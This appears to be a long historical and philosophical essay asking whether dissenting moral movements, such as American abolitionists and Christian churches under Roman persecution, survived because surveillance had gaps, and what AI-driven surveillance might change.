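# Imperfect surveillance and the survival of dissenting moral movements

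## The argument that moral change needs gaps in enforcement

A dissenting moral movement consists of people who hold and spread a moral view that their state or society punishes. Examples include American abolitionists, churches that met in secret, readers who copied banned texts in the Soviet bloc, and the first gay-rights groups. Each outlasted powerful people who wanted it gone. Surveillance means gathering and reading information about what people say and do and whom they meet. The authorities watching these movements always missed a good deal, and some writers credit the movements' survival to those gaps. They ask whether a society that caught every offender would ever have changed its mind about the offence.

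Artificial intelligence has made the question more practical, because software can now analyse much of what cameras and phone companies collect. In the extreme case, commanders could watch everybody using an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that follows their orders. They might then be able to keep today's offences illegal permanently, whatever later generations would have thought of them. How worrying this is depends a lot on whether past moral change needed gaps in enforcement.

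### Marlinspike's thought experiment

Soon after news broke of PRISM, a US programme that drew data from internet companies, the privacy software developer Moxie Marlinspike (2013) wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide* in reply to people who say they have nothing to hide. He noted that Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had made homosexuality illegal until 2001, and that Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana for personal use. He then imagined that the police in these states had been "100% effective" from the start, so that every potential offender expected to be "immediately identified, apprehended, and jailed". In that case, he argued, nobody in Colorado would have tried marijuana, and he could not see why its voters would have decided to legalise it.

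Laid out in steps, his reasoning runs like this:

1. People learn what to want from what they have lived through or watched others live through. Talk about an arrangement they have never met seldom does the same work.
2. While the law bans a practice, only lawbreakers can give anyone that experience.
3. Under perfect enforcement, a condition in which the authorities detect and punish every breach of a rule, the lawbreakers would be in jail or too frightened to begin.
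4. Voters who have never met a practice will not decide to permit it.
5. Therefore, under perfect enforcement, the bans would probably still stand.

Marlinspike says only that the changes seem quite unlikely in such a world. He is right to hedge, because the conclusion depends mostly on the first premise, which he supports only with an appeal to ordinary life. Any teenager, he says, knows that the experiences that matter are the ones that changed what you desire. That premise is plausible, and it makes the argument surprising, because the argument doesn't require censorship. A government could permit every pamphlet and speech and still keep its people's morals from changing, provided it caught every illegal act. Marlinspike also claims that the powerful will always encourage talk so long as nobody acts. That is plainly too strong, since the governments of the Soviet bloc tried to suppress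 typescripts.

The Minnesota case is also weaker evidence than it seems. Between 2001 and 2013 same-sex couples in the state could live together without breaking any sodomy law, so the public had twelve years of lawful examples before same-sex marriage became legal. If undetected lawbreaking was necessary, its effect came before 2001, by helping to end the sodomy laws or by building the community that later asked for marriage. Marlinspike's essay contains no evidence on either point. Marijuana is a better example for him, because by his account the people in Colorado and Washington who persuaded their neighbours by example were still breaking the law until shortly before it changed.

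### Schneier's sequence

The argument spread mostly through Bruce Schneier, a security technologist with a widely read blog. A month after Marlinspike's essay, Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quoted its central passage and compared it to the "outliers" of his book *Liars and Outliers*. Within a day, his readers replied that people can try a practice in another state and that strict enforcement of a foolish law builds pressure to repeal it. Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who also represented Edward Snowden, later used the examples and credited them to Schneier. At a panel on privacy, Wizner asked his audience to imagine sodomy and drug laws "perfectly enforced by surveillance", and said he wanted to defend doing wrong.

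Schneier's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (November 2018) restated the thought experiment as a series of stages. Queer relationships, he wrote, went from immoral and illegal, to somewhat moral and tolerated, to moral and legal, and marijuana was then somewhere in the middle. He added that surveillance also holds a society back because people who can see what their neighbours do in private will demand laws against it. His example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. With modern surveillance, he thought, the ban would have been much harder to evade, fewer people would have asked "what if we didn't?", and it might have lasted to this day.

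The latest version is a *Guardian* op-ed by Schneier and Jon Penney, a researcher on surveillance and censorship, which Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) announced on 8 July. It draws on Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025). In the full text, reprinted as Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, the sequence runs from immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, to moral and legal. The middle term has changed since 2018 from "tolerated", which describes officials who know and look away, to "moral but illegal", which describes a public whose morals have changed before its law has. Officials might still be quite willing to enforce that law.

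A larger shift is in how the harm happens. In Marlinspike's imagined state, the police remove offenders. Schneier and Penney worry mainly about the chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful or harmless speech and acts because someone may be watching. Penney describes it, in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), as a tendency to "self-censor and self-restrain our behavior for self-protective reasons". A government could frighten many people while jailing very few, and a study of arrests would then miss nearly all of the effect.

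### Experiments in living

Much earlier, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the reason for thinking that a society loses something when nobody may try an unpopular way of life. Because people are fallible, he argued in *On Liberty*, there should be "different experiments of living", with the worth of each way of life "proved practically" by those who care to try it. He thought only a few people would find anything better than established practice, but that without them human life would become "a stagnant pool". Nobody can identify these people beforehand, so a state whose enforcement stops every experiment also stops the valuable ones.

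Mill limited the freedom he defended to conduct "short of injury to others" and undertaken at one's own risk, a limit Marlinspike leaves out. Gaps in enforcement have no such limit, so they protect swindlers as well as couples. Mill also feared neighbours and custom at least as much as the police. In his own England, he wrote, everyone lived "as under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship", until it no longer occurred to people to have any inclination except for what was customary. If he was right, social pressure alone can keep a moral view from forming.

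Philosophers disagree about who runs such an experiment. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, contrasts two readings of Mill. Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 reading takes Mill's own life as the model case. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theories, which offered him no remedy when he went through a personal crisis. Ryan Muldoon's 2015 reading treats the experiments as collective and continuous, with diverse people discovering over time how to live with one another. The difference matters for anyone who has to hide. One person can test a way of life in private, but a group needs places to meet and years to see how things turn out, and every newcomer increases the risk of being found out. Some experiments need no hiding. Schliesser's main example is Robert Owen, who ran his industrial village of New Lanark as an explicit experiment in social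 principles and, because he was in charge, had no reason to conceal it.

Anderson has since built an account of moral progress around experiments that the powerful do not want. In the Examining Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral inquiry as finding out which principles people can "will together", that is, which ones everyone living under them could accept. This is partly an empirical question, and philosophers reasoning alone are badly placed to settle it. Her example is Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French thinker, who wanted equal rights for women at once but proposed to free slaves only over decades. She attributes the difference to bias. Slaveholders were biased in the same way on a larger scale. They wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, and abolitionists could debate them forever without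 result.

In Anderson's view, the slaves' own conduct answered the claim. Slaves escaped north in a steady stream, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Escaping, walking off the plantation without a pass and breaking tools each amounted to a declaration that the person did not accept the regime. Anderson calls this kind of action from below "contention", in which people complain about rules that others have imposed on them and disrupt the rules' ordinary operation, so that those in charge cannot carry on as before.

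Social movements advance moral change by building arrangements that show a new norm can function. According to the University of Bath's summary of one of Anderson's lectures, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, movements vindicate their moral claims by establishing new ways of living, though they may also be reactionary or fail. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) applies this idea to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation, when each society had to work out what free labour would mean. Freed people contested the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted them on moral argument alone. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) identifies reducing bias and experiments in living as two ways of discovering better norms.

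Anderson is writing about power here, and her argument applies to surveillance only by extension. Planters who stopped every escape would have ended the flight north, which is her best piece of evidence. But a recaptured runaway had still declared his refusal to be enslaved, and Anderson notes that televised violence against civil rights protesters embarrassed people in the North and pushed businesses to desegregate. Enforcement is dangerous to a movement when it prevents the act or hides the punishment, since punishment that the public sees can help the movement.

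### The five steps of suppression

Enforcement involves several tasks, and a gap in any one of them can let an offender escape punishment. Schneier and Penney compare the systems they fear to speed cameras "on steroids", and an ordinary speed camera is enough to illustrate these tasks.

1. Collect information. The camera records a car and its speed.
2. Read it. Somebody, or some program, compares the speed with the limit and makes out the number plate.
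3. Identify the person. The plate leads to a registered owner, who may not have been driving.
4. Decide whether to act. An official, or a rule, settles whether three miles an hour over the limit is worth a fine.
5. Act. The fine goes out, and somebody makes the owner pay it.

The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. To use invented figures, if each of the five steps works 80 per cent of the time, the driver is punished about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chance of punishment can't be higher than the chance of success at the weakest step. Suppose a city films every street, but its staff can look at only one recording in a hundred. It will catch at most one offender in a hundred this way, and more cameras would not raise that rate, though a machine that reviewed every recording would raise it a great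 deal.

The steps also involve three separate conditions that people tend to confuse: being watched, being identified and being punished. A marcher filmed in a crowd is watched, but nobody may ever learn her name. Schneier's 2018 essay describes somebody who reads about families being separated at the US border, visits the website of an immigrants' rights group, joins its mailing list and drives to a local meeting, where cameras can record her number plate and scan her face. She has been watched and is easy to identify, and although nobody has punished her, she may stop going. Marijuana use in Colorado shows that surveillance doesn't always lead to punishment. One reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that the state legalised marijuana after more than a decade of heightened surveillance following the attacks of September 2001, and guessed that the authorities had more important things to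 worry about.

All three can also happen within moments. Schneier and Penney describe the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras at a major intersection recognised his face, and a nearby billboard displayed it with his name, his citizen ID number and a message calling him untrustworthy.

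### Forming, spreading, winning

Hiding helps a moral movement more at some stages than at others. It keeps the movement safe, but a movement that stays completely hidden can't win. A moral view forms when a few people come to hold it and perhaps try living by it. It spreads when they persuade others and organise, and it wins when the wider society or its rulers change the rule. In Schneier's account of marijuana, somebody tried the drug and found it did little harm, then a counterculture formed, and then a political movement. He argues that gay people needed privacy for early experimentation and organising, but that publicity finally defeated the bigotry against them.

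A moral view can form long before it spreads. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown observes that people questioned slavery in many civilisations and that slaves periodically rose against it, yet no enduring moral campaign existed before the British abolitionists of the 1700s. He infers that abolition was contingent, since an inevitable movement should have appeared several times over. If so, a state that had crushed that one campaign early might have delayed abolition for a very long time. But the same history is evidence against treating gaps in enforcement as the main ingredient of moral change, because ancient states had enormous gaps and no lasting abolitionist movement grew in them for thousands of years. Gaps may be necessary for moral change, but they are not sufficient.

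### A historical claim and a forecast

Marlinspike, Schneier and Penney claim that dissenting movements survived because enforcement had gaps, and they predict that AI will close those gaps. Either claim could be true without the other. If movements instead survived because they had powerful friends, foreign refuges or large numbers, some would survive even if AI closed every gap. If gaps did save them, AI might still leave enough gaps open or create new ones.

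Thought experiments cannot establish the historical claim that dissenting moral movements survived because of gaps in enforcement. A list of surviving movements cannot either, because enforcement was also imperfect for the movements that died. Better evidence would come from comparing movements under tighter and looser surveillance, or from records showing that officials lacked information they would have acted on. Cases in which the police knew nearly everything and the movement still survived count against the claim.

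The forecast needs evidence about machines and the people who deploy them at each step, from collecting information to punishing people. Marlinspike noted that following somebody once took an agent per person, whereas phones now report their owners' locations continuously. By his account, the American carrier Sprint answered eight million police requests for customer locations in 2008. The bottleneck was reading what had been collected, and AI matters most directly there. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by The Argument, an online magazine, that a mass of recordings once too large to sort could now "all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". Neither observation shows that governments will decide to act on what they learn, or that they can punish everyone they find.

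Schneier and Penney write that AI surveillance has no real historical precursor, and that even the FBI's files on alleged communists and East Germany's network of informers look archaic beside it. If they are right, history can show what partial surveillance did to movements, but extending those findings to complete surveillance requires an argument that past cases can't supply.

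## Abolitionist presses and the mails in the United States

American abolitionism is a good first test of the historical claim because the same movement met two very different kinds of enforcement within one decade. A person could be killed in Georgia for distributing a pamphlet that was legal in Boston. The movement grew enormously in the North and nearly vanished from public life in the South. Northern abolitionists mostly put their names on what they printed, which suggests that their movement did not survive by escaping the authorities' notice.

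An abolitionist pamphlet needed a funder, a printer, a carrier, and someone to hand it to readers at its destination. The funding and printing happened mostly in the free states, so Southern authorities could intercept pamphlets only at the dock, the post office or the reader's door, unless Northern officials or mobs stopped them earlier.

### David Walker's *Appeal*

David Walker, a free black man from Wilmington, North Carolina, left the South in disgust at slavery and sold used clothing near the Boston waterfront. In September 1829 he published *An Appeal to the Colored Citizens of the World*. He argued that slavery defied God, so slaves had a right to resist it by force, and that white Americans would face destruction unless they repented. The first printing was between a few hundred and a few thousand copies, according to HUB History's podcast episode *Like a Trump of Coming Judgement*.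 Two more editions followed before he died in August 1830.

Walker gave copies to acquaintances travelling south and posted a few, though the post was riskier. Later he relied on itinerant preachers, migrant labourers and sailors of both races. The historian Marcus Rediker, interviewed for the Zinn Education Project's *Freedom Ship*, describes him sewing the pamphlet into sailors' clothing at his shop. Some accounts add that he sold these coats to men who did not know what was in the lining, hoping they would barter the coats for drink in a Southern port. HUB History repeats the story but doesn't vouch for the details.

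Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Spooked the South* recounts that sixty of the copies reached a black preacher in Savannah two weeks before Christmas 1829, and that he took them straight to the police. Walker sent another thirty to Thomas Lewis in Richmond, with a letter telling him to charge twelve cents or give them away. According to the Library of Virginia, Lewis had died, another free black man began distributing the copies, and the mayor recovered twenty of them. In Milledgeville, Georgia's capital, about twenty were found with a newspaper editor named Burritt. The Cabinet, a Georgia newspaper, reported in February 1830 that they were found by accident, and that Burritt had escaped prosecution on a technicality and apparently fled.

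Charleston's officials had more success against David Walker's *Appeal*. In March 1830 a white ship's steward, Edward Smith, brought in six copies that a well-dressed black man in Boston, almost certainly Walker, had asked him to distribute. The authorities heard about it, and a captain of the guard watched Smith hand over the last copy. Smith testified that he had never read the pamphlet. The court fined him $1,000 and sent him to prison for a year.

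These are the consignments that the police heard about, so they don't show what share got through. Walker sent about two hundred copies to Wilmington, roughly twice as many as to most other cities, and NCpedia, a North Carolina encyclopedia, reports that a slave thought to be his agent handed them out there. Smithsonian Magazine reports that police across the South failed to confiscate most copies, although some forces sent undercover agents into black communities. Even in Richmond, where officials had Walker's covering letter, ten of the thirty copies remained missing.

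The number of copies also understates how many people the *Appeal* reached. Walker wrote it to be read aloud to groups of free and enslaved people, according to the National Park Service's *David Walker*, so one literate person could read it to a whole room. HUB History describes couriers reading it in churches and in camps of runaways in the swamps of eastern North Carolina. A constable could burn a copy but could not find everyone who had heard it. Secret worship gave enslaved people other occasions to listen.

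Southern officials then tried to stop the pamphlet at its source. Savannah's mayor asked the mayor of Boston, Harrison Gray Otis, to punish Walker. Otis read the *Appeal*, called it "extremely bad", and concluded that Walker had broken no Massachusetts law. He sent men to question Walker, who said that he had written it and meant to circulate more copies at his own expense. Better surveillance would not have helped Otis. Of the five steps of suppression, he had already completed collection, reading and identification, but he had no power to act and settled for warning ship captains.

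Otis was not protecting Walker out of sympathy. He assured the governor of Virginia that Bostonians detested the pamphlet, and a Boston newspaper defended Georgia's new death penalty for circulating such writings. People in Georgia reportedly offered $1,000 for Walker dead and $10,000 for him alive. When he died the following summer, many suspected poison, although the Library of Virginia gives the cause as consumption.

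Southern legislatures responded quickly. Georgia's lawmakers stayed in session past 21 December 1829, when they were due to adjourn, and made it a capital crime to bring in or circulate writings meant to stir slaves to resistance. Georgia and North Carolina also kept black sailors out of their ports. Accounts disagree about how many states imposed the death penalty. Smithsonian Magazine mentions it only for Georgia, while the Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Walker’s Appeal … to the Colored Citizens of the World* lists South Carolina, Georgia, North Carolina and Louisiana. Virginia's assembly banned meetings to teach free black people and fined whites who taught slaves to read or write. These bans on teaching make sense as a response to poor surveillance, because a state that couldn't find every pamphlet could still reduce the number of people able to read one.

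The effect of the leaked copies is less clear. HUB History credits the *Appeal* with helping to inspire Nat Turner, who led a slave revolt in Virginia in August 1831, but the Library of Virginia, the more careful source here, says there is no evidence that Turner knew of it. There is better evidence that the *Appeal* badly frightened white Southerners.

### The postal campaign of 1835

By 1831 Southern complaints had shifted to *The Liberator*, the abolitionist newspaper that William Lloyd Garrison began printing in Boston that January. In October, after Turner's revolt, the South Carolina senator Robert Hayne received a copy from an unknown sender. In *Letter from U.S. Senator Robert Y. Hayne*, he asked Otis to find out whose handwriting was on the enclosed copy. The same month a "Vigilance Association" in Columbia, South Carolina, offered $1,500 for the conviction of any white person caught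 circulating *The Liberator* or Walker's pamphlet. *Incendiary Publications*, in Baltimore's *Niles' Register*, carried the notice and raised the possibility that people were attaching far too much importance to such papers.

Four years later the abolitionists gave up concealment altogether. The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833 and based in New York, decided to mail its literature across the country, including the South. Its main backers were Arthur and Lewis Tappan, two wealthy evangelical brothers. Philanthropy Roundtable's *American Anti-Slavery Society* reports that the campaign received $30,000 in donations and that steam-powered presses allowed it to produce over a million pieces in ten months. Far fewer went south. *Assorting Mail* (elektratig, 2009), a blog post on the historian Lacy Ford's account, gives a figure of tens of thousands.

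The society carefully chose ministers, legislators, businessmen and judges to receive its papers, hoping to persuade them that slavery was wrong. Most had never asked for them. The society had no need to smuggle anything to such men and could use the mail openly, but this put the whole shipment through a handful of post offices, each run by one official who could recognise a bundle of newspapers from New York.

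The first large batch of abolitionist papers reached Charleston at the end of July 1835. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, declined to distribute it, locked it up and wrote to Washington for instructions. On the night of 29 July a small group known as the Lynch Men forced a window with a crowbar and took the sacks. According to the historian Richard John in BackStory's *How Much Is Too Much*, they didn't have to search because somebody had already marked those sacks as suspicious. The next night they burned the papers, along with effigies of three abolitionists, before a crowd that John puts at 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. American Experience's *Burning Abolitionist Literature* puts the crowd at 3,000.

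Postmaster General Amos Kendall replied to Huger that local circumstances could excuse him from delivering the mail. He wrote that postmasters had an obligation to the law but "a higher one to the communities in which we live". Time puts this exchange after the riot, so Kendall would have been approving what Charleston had done more than causing it. By then a former governor and four other men had set up a committee to inspect arriving steamships, and it claimed the right to burn whatever it objected to.

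Kendall's policy let a postmaster in any town decide which printed matter its citizens received. The society saw the danger at once, and a circular quoted by the auction house Cowan's in *Autograph Letter, signed on Printed Circular of the American Anti-Slavery Society* warned Americans of "ten thousand censors of the Press", each with a right to inspect whatever anybody posted. The warning was shrewd because a Northerner who cared little about slaves might still object to a postmaster going through his letters.

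President Andrew Jackson wanted to go further than Kendall. In his annual message he asked Congress for "severe penalties" for posting publications meant to incite slaves to insurrection, but the Senate declined to pass such a law, as the Library of America (2016) recounts. Northern politicians objected that it would violate their constituents' freedom of speech and of the press. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, one of slavery's foremost defenders, also opposed it. He considered it a threat to state sovereignty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*. Calhoun did not object to keeping abolitionist papers out of Charleston, but he did not want the federal government to decide the matter.

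Southern postmasters continued to withhold abolitionist papers without a federal statute, while New York printers kept producing them. A national law like the one Jackson requested might have exposed the senders to federal prosecution in their own cities. The men who blocked such a law agreed on almost nothing about slavery. Jackson's proposal was probably the closest the Northern movement came to facing a single authority able to punish it.

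People within reach of hostile officials had a harder time. In August 1835, constables in Washington, D.C., arrested Reuben Crandall, a physician, on charges of seditious libel over abolitionist papers. A mob tried to hang him, and the mayor had to call out the militia. The jury acquitted him, but he had spent nearly eight months in jail because he couldn't pay the very high bail, and he caught tuberculosis there. He died in January 1838. His case showed Washington residents that taking an abolitionist newspaper could lead to months in jail and serious illness, even if a jury acquitted them.

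### Lovejoy at Alton

Northern presses weren't safe from violence. Elijah Lovejoy, a Presbyterian minister from Maine, edited a religious newspaper, the *Observer*, in St. Louis, in the slave state of Missouri. When he began to attack slavery there, some of the city's leading men, among them Thomas Hart Benton, a major Missouri politician, announced that free speech did not cover criticism of slavery, according to the Library of Congress's *Today in History*. As mob violence increased, Lovejoy moved his family and paper across the Mississippi to Alton, in the free state of Illinois.

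The attacks on Lovejoy continued after he moved. Accounts differ on how many presses he lost and where. The University of Illinois Library's *Elijah P. Lovejoy, “Liberty’s Martyr”* counts three before he settled in Alton and a fourth on the night he died, while the Library of Congress says only that mobs had destroyed his presses several times.

Lovejoy's last press reached Alton, a town of about 2,500 people, by steamboat early on 7 November 1837. His supporters hid it in a stone warehouse and guarded it with a small volunteer militia. By nightfall an angry crowd had gathered outside. The two sides exchanged shots, and someone in the mob set fire to the roof. When Lovejoy, two days short of his thirty-fifth birthday, ran out to stop the fire, the attackers shot him dead and then wrecked the press.

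The press stayed hidden for less than a day. A printing press is heavy and a weekly newspaper is public, so an editor in a small town couldn't have kept his location from his neighbours for long. Being in a free state didn't protect Lovejoy either. Nobody was ever convicted of killing him, which shows that officials there could fail to enforce the law against murder when the victim was unpopular.

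The mob that killed Elijah Lovejoy controlled Alton but not Boston, New York or Cincinnati, and it did not stop the abolitionist movement. According to American Heritage's *1837 One Hundred And Fifty Years Ago* (1987), the killing aroused resentment in the North and greatly strengthened the abolitionists. Lovejoy's brothers published a memoir of him in 1838.

Other editors avoided hostile officials by printing outside their jurisdiction. In January 1836 James Birney printed the first issues of the Ohio Anti-Slavery Society's weekly, *The Philanthropist*, in New Richmond, Ohio. He had always meant to publish in Cincinnati, but he had already had trouble with its mayor and wanted a few issues out before he came under the mayor's jurisdiction. Everybody knew who Birney was and what he was printing, but in New Richmond he was beyond the mayor's authority. He moved into the city that April, and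 the paper lasted until 1843.

### Why open organising vanished in the South

In 1827 the slave states had more antislavery societies than the free states did, by the estimate of Benjamin Lundy, a Quaker editor. These Southern societies were mostly in the upper South, and many of their members wanted a gradual emancipation that would offend as few people as possible. By 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society had 1,346 local chapters, overwhelmingly in the free states, and open societies had all but disappeared from the South. The comparison is rough, since the later chapters demanded immediate emancipation. The Southern societies may also have been weakening before the panic over Walker. Still, the centre of the movement had plainly moved north within about ten years.

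Southern states had no secret police, so much of the watching fell to people who were already there for other reasons. Postmasters saw the newspapers and port officials saw the crews. Slave patrols, companies of white men who stopped slaves on the roads to check their passes, could search cabins. North Carolina added a network of paid spies during the search for Walker's pamphlet. Rewards like Columbia's gave any neighbour a reason to inform.

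A society that meets openly is easy to suppress this way because it needs officers, a room and a regular supply of literature, each of which reveals its members. In a Southern town, the people who noticed a meeting were often the same people who would punish those attending, so little could go wrong between identifying someone and acting. The crowd at Charleston's bonfire, which included perhaps one in seven white residents, did not need a court. Black Southerners ran much greater risks than whites. During the hunt for the *Appeal*, a black carpenter in North Carolina was killed, while Burritt, a white editor with about twenty copies, was able to leave the state.

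Southerners who opposed slavery had good reason to leave if they could, as David Walker did before he wrote the *Appeal*, and those who stayed had good reason to keep quiet. Public opinion in the South would therefore have looked more united than it was, though no count exists of the people who kept quiet.

### What the gaps contributed

The Northern movement survived mostly for reasons other than imperfect surveillance. Walker acknowledged who he was when the mayor's men came, the Tappans were famous enough for New Orleans to put a $20,000 bounty on Arthur's head, and the society's mailings showed where they came from. The abolitionists survived because Massachusetts had no law against what they did, the Senate refused to create a national one, and mobs could control only their own towns. Perfect surveillance would not have given Otis a law to enforce or Jackson the Senate's support.

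A supporter of Marlinspike's argument could reply that this misses the point, because Marlinspike was writing about acts that the law already forbids. The evidence supports him much better in the South, where antislavery agitation was a crime. Undetected copies in Wilmington and Richmond, sailors whom nobody searched and readings in the swamps kept abolitionist ideas circulating among enslaved people after the open societies had gone. Southern officials were willing to punish anyone they found, so with a reliable informer on every ship and in every slave quarter they would surely have stopped nearly all of it. But the gaps in surveillance preserved only the circulation of ideas, not an organisation that could meet, recruit in public or petition a legislature.

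The Northern movement also relied on gaps in Southern surveillance, because some of the people who escaped slavery became its most persuasive speakers. Rediker estimates that thousands escaped by sea, and he argues that conflict over fugitives was central to the quarrel that led to the Civil War. Frederick Douglass, who fled Maryland, became a leader of the American Anti-Slavery Society and often spoke at its meetings. If the slave states had caught every runaway, Northern audiences would have heard far less from people who had been slaves. The movement would probably still have existed, since Walker, Garrison and Lovejoy were all born free.

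## Churches that met in secret

Northern abolitionists could sign what they printed because the officials who wanted to punish them had no authority where they lived. Members of banned churches seldom had such a refuge. They lived for years among the people who wanted them to stop, so their churches are a better test of whether gaps in surveillance keep a movement alive. The churches also needed much less than the abolitionists did, since a congregation can manage without a newspaper or a friendly legislature, and its members can pass a moral view to their children without winning over the country.

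### Doing without a building

A church that meets openly gives officials an address, a timetable, a pastor to arrest and often a list of members. A secret church needs substitutes for these. Members meet in somebody's home, where a few visitors attract little notice. When the group outgrows the room it splits, and one of its members, usually somebody with an ordinary job and no formal training, leads the new half. People memorize hymns and passages of scripture in case the police take the books. A newcomer gets in because an existing member knows him and vouches for him, so the group doesn't need a membership list.

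Splitting a congregation into small groups limits the harm one informer can do. If 300 believers meet in one hall, an informer who attends for a few months could name nearly all of them. If they meet in fifteen groups of twenty, and only the leaders know people in other groups, an ordinary member can betray nineteen people, and a leader who knows all the other leaders can betray thirty-three. This arrangement is called a cell structure. It limits betrayal, but isolated groups can drift apart in doctrine, and a church that admits only friends of friends has trouble reaching strangers.

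A divorce case in Vladivostok in October 1974 shows how personal trust can hold up under questioning. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Persecution of Religious Believers, 1974* (1974), part of a bulletin that Soviet dissidents typed and passed on, reports that a marine biologist sued for custody of his three small children because his wife, Svetlana Vardapetyan, was a Baptist. Witnesses told the court that she read the Gospel aloud and that her son thanked God after eating. The judge asked who led her congregation and who gave her religious literature. She refused to answer, and the court gave all the children to their father. The state had identified one believer beyond doubt but, at least in that courtroom, did not get the names the judge had asked for.

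### Trajan's rule

Roman policy at first was not to search for Christians. About the year 112, Pliny wrote to the emperor Trajan (*Letters 10.96-97*) from the province he governed in what is now northern Turkey, asking what to do about them. He had asked each accused person three times whether he was a Christian and had executed those who persisted, except for Roman citizens, whom he sent to Rome. Accusations multiplied once the trials began, and someone published an anonymous list of names.

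Pliny tested people who denied being Christians by making them pray to the gods in words he dictated, offer incense and wine to the emperor's statue and curse Christ. He had heard that real Christians could not be forced to do these things. Some of the accused said they had left the faith, a few of them twenty-five years earlier. They said the Christians used to meet before dawn on a fixed day to sing a hymn and swear not to steal, cheat or commit adultery, and then gather again later for a shared meal. They had given up the meal after Pliny banned political associations, an early example of a chilling effect. Pliny then tortured two slave women whom the Christians called deaconesses, and found nothing worse than "excessive superstition".

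Pliny learnt when the Christians met and what they did there from denunciations and interrogation alone. He believed the faith had spread through cities, villages and farms, so he could have found many more Christians. Trajan replied that they "are not to be sought out", though officials should punish those who were denounced and proved guilty. Anyone who worshipped the Roman gods would go free, and prosecutions could not use anonymous accusations.

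Trajan had told his officials to skip the first of the five steps of suppression and leave it to private accusers who were willing to come forward. Christians knew about this rule. Late in the second century, the Christian writer Tertullian noted that "search for us has been forbidden" (SermonIndex translation). The rule protected a Christian who got on with his neighbours, but one with an enemy could still die for his faith, and any later emperor could change the policy.

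### A certificate for every household

Decius, who became emperor in 249, took nearly the opposite approach. He ordered the people of the empire to sacrifice to the gods in front of local officials and get a certificate proving they had done so. This was an early attempt to check a whole population. Officials no longer needed informers to identify suspects, because everyone had to come forward.

The text of the order is lost, but some of the paperwork survived in Egypt. Schubert (2016), in *On the Form and Content of the Certificates of Pagan Sacrifice*, studied forty-six papyrus certificates from June and July 250, thirty-four of them from a single village, Theadelphia. Claytor published another, from papyri that had lain in a college archive until 2014.

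The procedure in Theadelphia ran as follows:

1. The villager went to a scribe, who wrote out a request addressed to the officials in charge of the sacrifices. It stated that the applicant had always sacrificed to the gods and had now, in their presence, poured a libation, sacrificed and tasted the meat.
2. The scribe left a blank space above the date.
3. The villager performed the rite before two commissioners, Aurelius Serenus and Aurelius Hermas.
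4. An assistant filled the space with a statement that the two had seen the applicant sacrificing.
5. Hermas, who could barely write, usually added his signature in large, clumsy letters.

Officials kept copies of the certificates. Two identical certificates survive for one woman, Aurelia Charis, and Schubert concludes that the Theadelphia papers were the village official's own file. Applicants presumably kept another copy to show on demand. In nearby villages, scribes often recorded the applicant's age or scars, which would have made it harder to use somebody else's certificate.

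Schubert thinks tasting the sacrificial meat mattered most. People could slip away from a public sacrifice, or stand at the back and tell themselves they had taken no part, but they could do neither if they had to eat the meat. Christians also believed that the food polluted them.

One certificate belonged to a priestess of the Egyptian god Petesouchos. It bears the number 433, apparently its place in a roll of certificates from the district capital, where 433 Christian households would be very surprising at that date. The order therefore seems to have covered everyone, except probably the Jews. The historian Robin Lane Fox objected that checking every Roman would have been a bureaucratic nightmare. Other scholars have replied that Rome already had a system for taking a census. Schubert agrees, and adds that the officials left much of the work to the villagers, who had to find a scribe and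 apply for their certificates.

It is less clear whether officials could tell who had stayed away. Certificates recorded only the people who came, so to find the others the commissioners would have needed a complete list of residents. Clarke (1969), in *Some Observations on the Persecution of Decius*, gives reasons to doubt that tax rolls could supply one. Tax rules exempted people by age and status, and Egypt's poll tax seems to have disappeared by this time. Schubert, however, thinks few people in Egypt could have slipped through. But Egypt had an unusually thorough bureaucracy, and checks may have been much looser in provinces where no certificates survive.

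### Getting round the order

Some Christians bought the certificate without sacrificing. *The Epistles of Cyprian* sets out the excuse such a person might give, which was that he had told the magistrate, himself or through someone else, that he was a Christian, could not sacrifice and would pay to be let off. Cyprian, then bishop of Carthage, had reason to describe these people kindly, because he wanted the church to treat them more gently than those who had sacrificed. Even so, his account shows that the weak point was the magistrate, who knew the man was a Christian and still certified the opposite. Anyone reading the files later would have counted that Christian as a loyal worshipper of the gods.

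Buying a certificate did not always free a Christian from further demands. Clarke notes that a Spanish bishop who had bought one still had to declare before an imperial official that he had denied Christ.

Other Christians fled or hid. Dionysius, bishop of Alexandria, described his escape in a letter that survives in *The Church History of Eusebius*. As soon as the order came out, the governor sent an agent to find him. The agent searched roads, rivers and fields while Dionysius stayed at home for four days, because he never thought a fugitive would be there. Soldiers caught the bishop after he left, but guests from a country wedding burst in and the guards ran away. Dionysius was defending himself against a charge of cowardice, so he had a motive to stress how long he had waited. The rescue still illustrates how weak the state's power was outside a city. Cyprian also went into hiding, and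 he assumed that his less prominent clergy could carry on in Carthage without attracting attention.

Another of Dionysius's letters, also preserved by Eusebius, is mostly about martyrs and others who held firm under torture, but it also describes many who gave way. He recalls prominent Christians hurrying forward out of fear. Some trembled at the altar, others insisted they had never been Christians, and still others gave in after prison or torture. The order was quite effective at producing outward conformity.

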